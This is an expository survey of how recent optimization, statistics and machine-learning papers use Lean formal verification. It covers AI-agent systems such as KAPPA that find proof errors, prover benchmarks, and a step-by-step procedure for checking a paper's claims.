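This also covers larger errors. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, the main part of the formula is 25 million, while d² is 100 million. The constant c is unspecified, so neither number is a forecast for an actual optimizer.

Both theorems assume exact values, whereas a real simulator rounds. Rounding doesn't weaken the lower bounds, because an algorithm that works with rounded values could also take exact ones and round them itself. Rounding may affect Protasov's method, whose guarantee assumes exact values.

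The bounds are also limited to the hardest functions in a large class. Kerger's examples have sharp kinks, and the paper leaves open whether smooth convex functions also need many more than d queries. The theorem bounds only the number of queries, so an algorithm may take unlimited time to choose each one.

Some developers train large models from loss values alone because computing gradients takes too much memory. Their losses are usually not convex, so they have to run the optimizer to find out how many loss evaluations it needs.

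### Which version of a theorem Lean checked

Kerger writes in the introduction that the near-quadratic lower bound was verified in Lean, but according to the appendix, the verification covers an earlier version of the result, for accuracy of order 1/d³. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro proved that version in 148 minutes. A further 230-minute run led to the version in the paper, for accuracy of order 1/√d. Its proof uses Urysohn's inequality, a result about the widths of convex sets. Formalizing that inequality would need much more convex geometry than the available Lean libraries contain.

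For d = 10,000, 1/d³ is 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁷/√d is 10⁻⁹. An algorithm that comes within 10⁻¹² has also come within 10⁻⁹, so a lower bound at the coarser accuracy is the stronger theorem. The kernel has therefore checked a weaker theorem than the main one. The evidence for the main theorem is good, but it comes from people reading proofs. Kerger has personally checked the proof, and a theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which uses a different method, gives a bound of the same order for deterministic algorithms too.

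The prompt also helped prevent the AI from proving the wrong theorem. It defined the problem exactly and listed results that would not count, such as bounds for rounded values. It allowed up to 64 agents to work at once and assigned some to look for particular mistakes, such as answers that no single function could produce. A formal statement fixed in advance serves the same purpose, but a kernel enforces it.

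Other recent papers vary in how much they formalize:

- *BFGS on Convex Nonsmooth Functions* (2026) studies a standard optimizer that estimates curvature from successive gradients.
- *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) asks how many function values a class of nonconvex problems requires.
- *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) compares the loss over a whole distribution with the loss on a sample.

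| Paper | Checked in Lean | Not checked in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Kerger | Lower bound at accuracy of order 1/d³ | Lower bound at accuracy 10⁻⁷/√d |
| *BFGS on Convex Nonsmooth Functions* | All 38 numbered statements | None of the numbered statements |
| *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* | The main bounds, including one for randomized algorithms | Several further bounds and the results of two appendices |
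| *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* | An identity, some bounds and a series with its error estimate | The theorems on moments and the numerical calculations |

All four papers state these limits, so a reader can find them without opening the code. The phrase "verified in Lean" in an abstract would not show the differences.

Reports of comparator checks need the same care. In the first project of *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, the file with the target statements imported the proof development, so readers had to understand the statements through definitions in the same files as the proofs. A later project puts the statements in a separate layer without proofs.

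### A convergence theorem that lost a premise

AI systems can also check theorems that researchers have relied on for years. In *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos*, Yang examined a theorem about *actor-critic* learning, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. Neuroscientists use the theorem to explain how animals learn which of their actions led to a reward.

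Yang found that the theorem is false in the form that researchers commonly repeat. That form leaves out the premise that the learned quantities stay bounded, and without it they can grow forever. A much simpler learning rule shows how this can happen. Start with a number x and update it at step n by

> x ← x − x³/n

If x starts at 0.5, it shrinks toward 0. If it starts at 10, the next value is −990, and x never settles down. The claim that x converges to 0 is therefore false for this rule, but it becomes a true theorem if we assume that x stays bounded.

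Kairos, Yang's system of AI agents, combines Lean with randomized tests and a simulation of neurons. Twelve theorems about the corrected statement have complete Lean proofs, and two more depend on listed axioms that a companion library proves. Three of the theorems are deliberate counterexamples to the faulty version of the statement.

The simulation instead concerns whether animals behave as the model predicts. It fitted published data on 55 actions with an error of 4.4%, and it predicts how a genetic change in mice should shift the time window in which a reward affects earlier actions. A Lean proof can't confirm that prediction. Measurements of the mice could refute it, but the corrected theorem would still be true.

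### Errors in published statistics proofs

Most AI provers look for any proof of a given statement. She and Wang (2026) built KAPPA, a system of language-model agents that instead translates a paper's own proof into Lean step by step. If a step fails, KAPPA records where, so the result is evidence about the written argument. The Navier–Stokes formalization did not provide this kind of check.

KAPPA gives each numbered result in a paper one of four verdicts:

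- verified, with no further conditions
- verified on condition that certain named inputs are true, such as a lemma the paper cites
- an issue in the statement or proof, confirmed by a second agent
- unfinished, with the reason

She and Wang tested it on three published papers whose authors had later corrected them. The agents received the uncorrected versions and had no network access. In all three papers, the agents found the error at the step identified in the correction.

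One of these papers is about *e-values*, which measure evidence as the payoff of a bet. If the hypothesis being tested is true, the expected payoff should be at most 1, even for someone who chooses when to stop. The paper claimed this for forecasts made several periods ahead. KAPPA's counterexample uses one fair coin flip that determines the outcomes of both periods 3 and 4. A bet on period 4 raises the e-value from 1 to 3/2 if it wins. The tester knows after period 3 whether the bet will win, so they can wait for the 3/2 if it will and stop at 1 if it won't. Their expected payoff is then 5/4, so the claim is false.

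In the other two papers, the conclusion still held despite the published error. A proof about sums of heavy-tailed random variables used an inequality in the wrong direction, and KAPPA suggested a shorter repair than the authors' own. A proof about Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random sampling method, relied on a condition that fails when a parameter β lies between 2 and log₂6, about 2.585. The authors posted a correction giving exactly this range seven years after the paper.

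KAPPA also found nine problems that the corrections don't mention, two in the e-value paper and seven in the heavy-tails paper. She and Wang confirmed all nine by hand. Most are missing conditions in extreme cases, but two are theorems that are false as stated. They found no false alarms in the three papers.

We can't use these results to estimate how common errors are in statistics, because She and Wang chose papers with known errors. The models may also have seen two of the corrections in training, though the correction to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo paper appeared after their training data ended. For that paper, She and Wang limited the check to results around the known error.

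She and Wang tested what the extra procedure contributes by also giving the same papers directly to Claude Opus 5.5, once with Lean and once in a chat without tools.

| Method | Correct verdicts, out of 23 | Backed by a complete Lean proof of the paper's statement | Hidden assumption, narrower statement or no Lean evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAPPA | 23 | 15 | 0 |
| Model with Lean | 20 | 12 | 6 |
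| Model in a chat | 21 | 0 | 13 |

The chat was almost as accurate as KAPPA, but its users would have had to redo the checks to find out which 21 of its verdicts were correct. With KAPPA, people still have to compare the formal statements with the paper and decide whether the named inputs are true. Each of the first runs on the three papers took two to three hours and cost $36 to $65.

KAPPA leaves repairs to the authors, with good reason. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that researchers use on their own papers, and which pauses so they can clarify ambiguous statements. Five of seven results in one of its developers' papers needed revision, as did 15 of 29 in another. The first paper gives a formula for a treatment's effect under extreme conditions. In a counterexample that met all the stated premises, the formula gave 3/2, but the true effect was 3/4.

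The repaired result has additional premises. One is that, among cases with the same measured characteristics and the same unobserved noise, those that received the treatment would have had the same average outcomes without it as those that did not receive it. Lean can check that the formula follows from the premises. Whether this premise holds for a real treatment depends on who received it and why, and no one can test the premise directly because the noise is unobserved. Assigning the treatment at random would make the premise true.

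### AI provers on learning theory

In *FormalML*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI provers fill gaps in proofs about machine learning. They took 4,937 steps from two Lean libraries, including the one with the Rademacher bound, and asked each prover to supply the missing proofs.

| Method | Steps proved |
|---|---|
| Best AI prover, one attempt | 27.0% |
| Lean's automatic tactics, combined | 48.7% |
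| Best AI prover, 32 attempts | 63.2% |

Longer steps were harder to prove. When the original proof of a step took five lines, the best prover succeeded on 33.4% of such steps, even with 128 attempts at each. Choosing the right library theorems was also hard. Of the steps that need such theorems, a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 58.4% without help, 71.9% when given exactly the right theorems, and 65.8% when given a list of 20 that mixed the right theorems with irrelevant ones.

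The provers in this test had at most 8 billion parameters, and the strongest wrote whole proofs without seeing Lean's error messages. Current agents use much larger models, read the error messages and try again for hours. They have gone from filling in single steps to formalizing entire papers, as with the 38 statements about BFGS. But researchers tend to publish Lean code when the formalization has worked, so we can't tell from these papers how often agents fail. Running current agents on the same 4,937 steps would allow a direct comparison with the smaller provers.

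### Should machine-learning papers include Lean proofs?

The 2026 ICML tutorial *Proving Theorems with Lean and Machine Learning* warned that AI-written proofs can hide subtle errors and that checking them by hand takes a lot of time and expertise. To address this, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that suitable machine-learning theory papers include a Lean formalization, especially those with self-contained results about simplified models.

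Their own paper is an example. It studies *tree tensor networks*, which combine their inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. One of the simplest is the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)². The loss is flat at a = b = 0, but this point is not a local minimum, because a small increase in both weights lowers the loss. Furman and colleagues prove more generally that if a tree tensor network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum whose weights are the smallest that produce the same output is a global minimum.

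AI models wrote Lean proofs of this theorem and one other, and comparator checked both. The work exposed a case that the written proof had missed, in which the target is zero everywhere. The paper also predicts that later papers will reuse its definitions of the network and loss, which would make it easier to compare the assumptions of different theorems.

Cost is the most obvious objection, and Furman and colleagues can't answer it from their own project because they kept no complete record of computing time or expense. KAPPA's cost of $36 to $65 per paper suggests the computing is affordable. Human reading may be the larger burden, and some theorems need libraries that don't exist yet. If conferences rewarded Lean proofs too strongly, researchers might choose theorems that Mathlib can already handle over more useful ones. Furman and colleagues left out a corollary because its proof needs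 advanced geometry. Limiting the proposal to "suitable" results is therefore sensible.

A Lean proof is also of little use if nobody reads the formal statement. Furman and colleagues compared the two main statements and their definitions with the paper, but they did not systematically match the intermediate results. The Lean code defines the network by a different formula from the main text, and the argument that the two definitions agree is written out on paper, not in Lean, so reviewers would have to read it. If a conference required Lean files without finding reviewers to do this, it would get code that compiles but whose meaning nobody has checked.

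The most important objection for machine learning is that a checked theorem can make an untested claim look better supported than it is. Furman and colleagues study why some targets, such as parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd), are hard for neural networks to learn. They prove on paper that a tree tensor network for parity has a very flat point partway through learning. With 20 inputs, moving a small distance r from that point lowers the loss by at most a constant times r¹¹. They conjecture that the point is even flatter, which they checked numerically for 4 and 8 inputs, and they suggest that similar points may slow learning on other hard targets.

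The paper therefore contains kernel-checked theorems, theorems proved on paper, a conjecture with numerical support, and a possible explanation of how networks learn. Furman and colleagues put a Lean logo in the margin beside only the formalized statements, and write that whether the simplified model captures the real phenomenon "remains an empirical question". The proposal is worth adopting if individual statements are labelled like this, because a single badge for the whole paper would make the objection much harder to answer.

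### A checking procedure

Suppose a paper introduces an optimizer that uses only function values. The paper proves an upper bound on the number of function evaluations the optimizer needs for convex losses, provides Lean code for the proof, and reports that the optimizer fine-tunes a language model twice as fast as competing optimizers. The following steps divide the checking among readers, Lean's kernel and experiments.

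1. A reader lists the claims and decides what kind each one is. The limit for convex losses is a theorem. "Twice as fast" is a result of particular runs, and extending it to other models makes it a claim about an observed regularity.
2. A reader compares every formal statement, including its definitions, with the wording in the paper. Any numbered result without Lean code, and any difference in constants or accuracy, goes on a list of things the kernel has not checked.
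3. The kernel checks the proofs against statements fixed in advance, and a second kernel rechecks them. The list of axioms shows whether the proofs assume anything unusual.
4. The kernel checks an example that satisfies all the premises at once. A reader judges whether the example resembles the problems for which people will use the optimizer.
5. A reader compares the algorithm in the theorem with the code that produced the experiments. The two may differ in the loss function, as in one of the ICML reproductions, or in momentum, rounding or step size.
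6. Measurements test the premises on the actual loss. For convexity, experimenters can compute the loss at two settings of the weights and at the midpoint. If the midpoint's loss is clearly higher than the average of the other two, the loss is not convex. Passing many such tests would not prove that it is.
7. Experimenters repeat the comparison with new random seeds and tune the rival methods equally carefully. They then try other models and tasks.
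8. Measurements test whether the theorem explains the speed. If the limit grows like d², experimenters can train 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 weights and see whether the number of evaluations rises about a hundredfold each time. If it barely rises, the limit may be correct but it doesn't explain the cost of training.
9. A reader returns to the abstract and checks that every claim there has the support it appears to have.

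The steps can have different outcomes for the same paper. If the midpoint test shows that the loss is not convex, the theorem is still true, but only the experiments support the claim that the optimizer is twice as fast.
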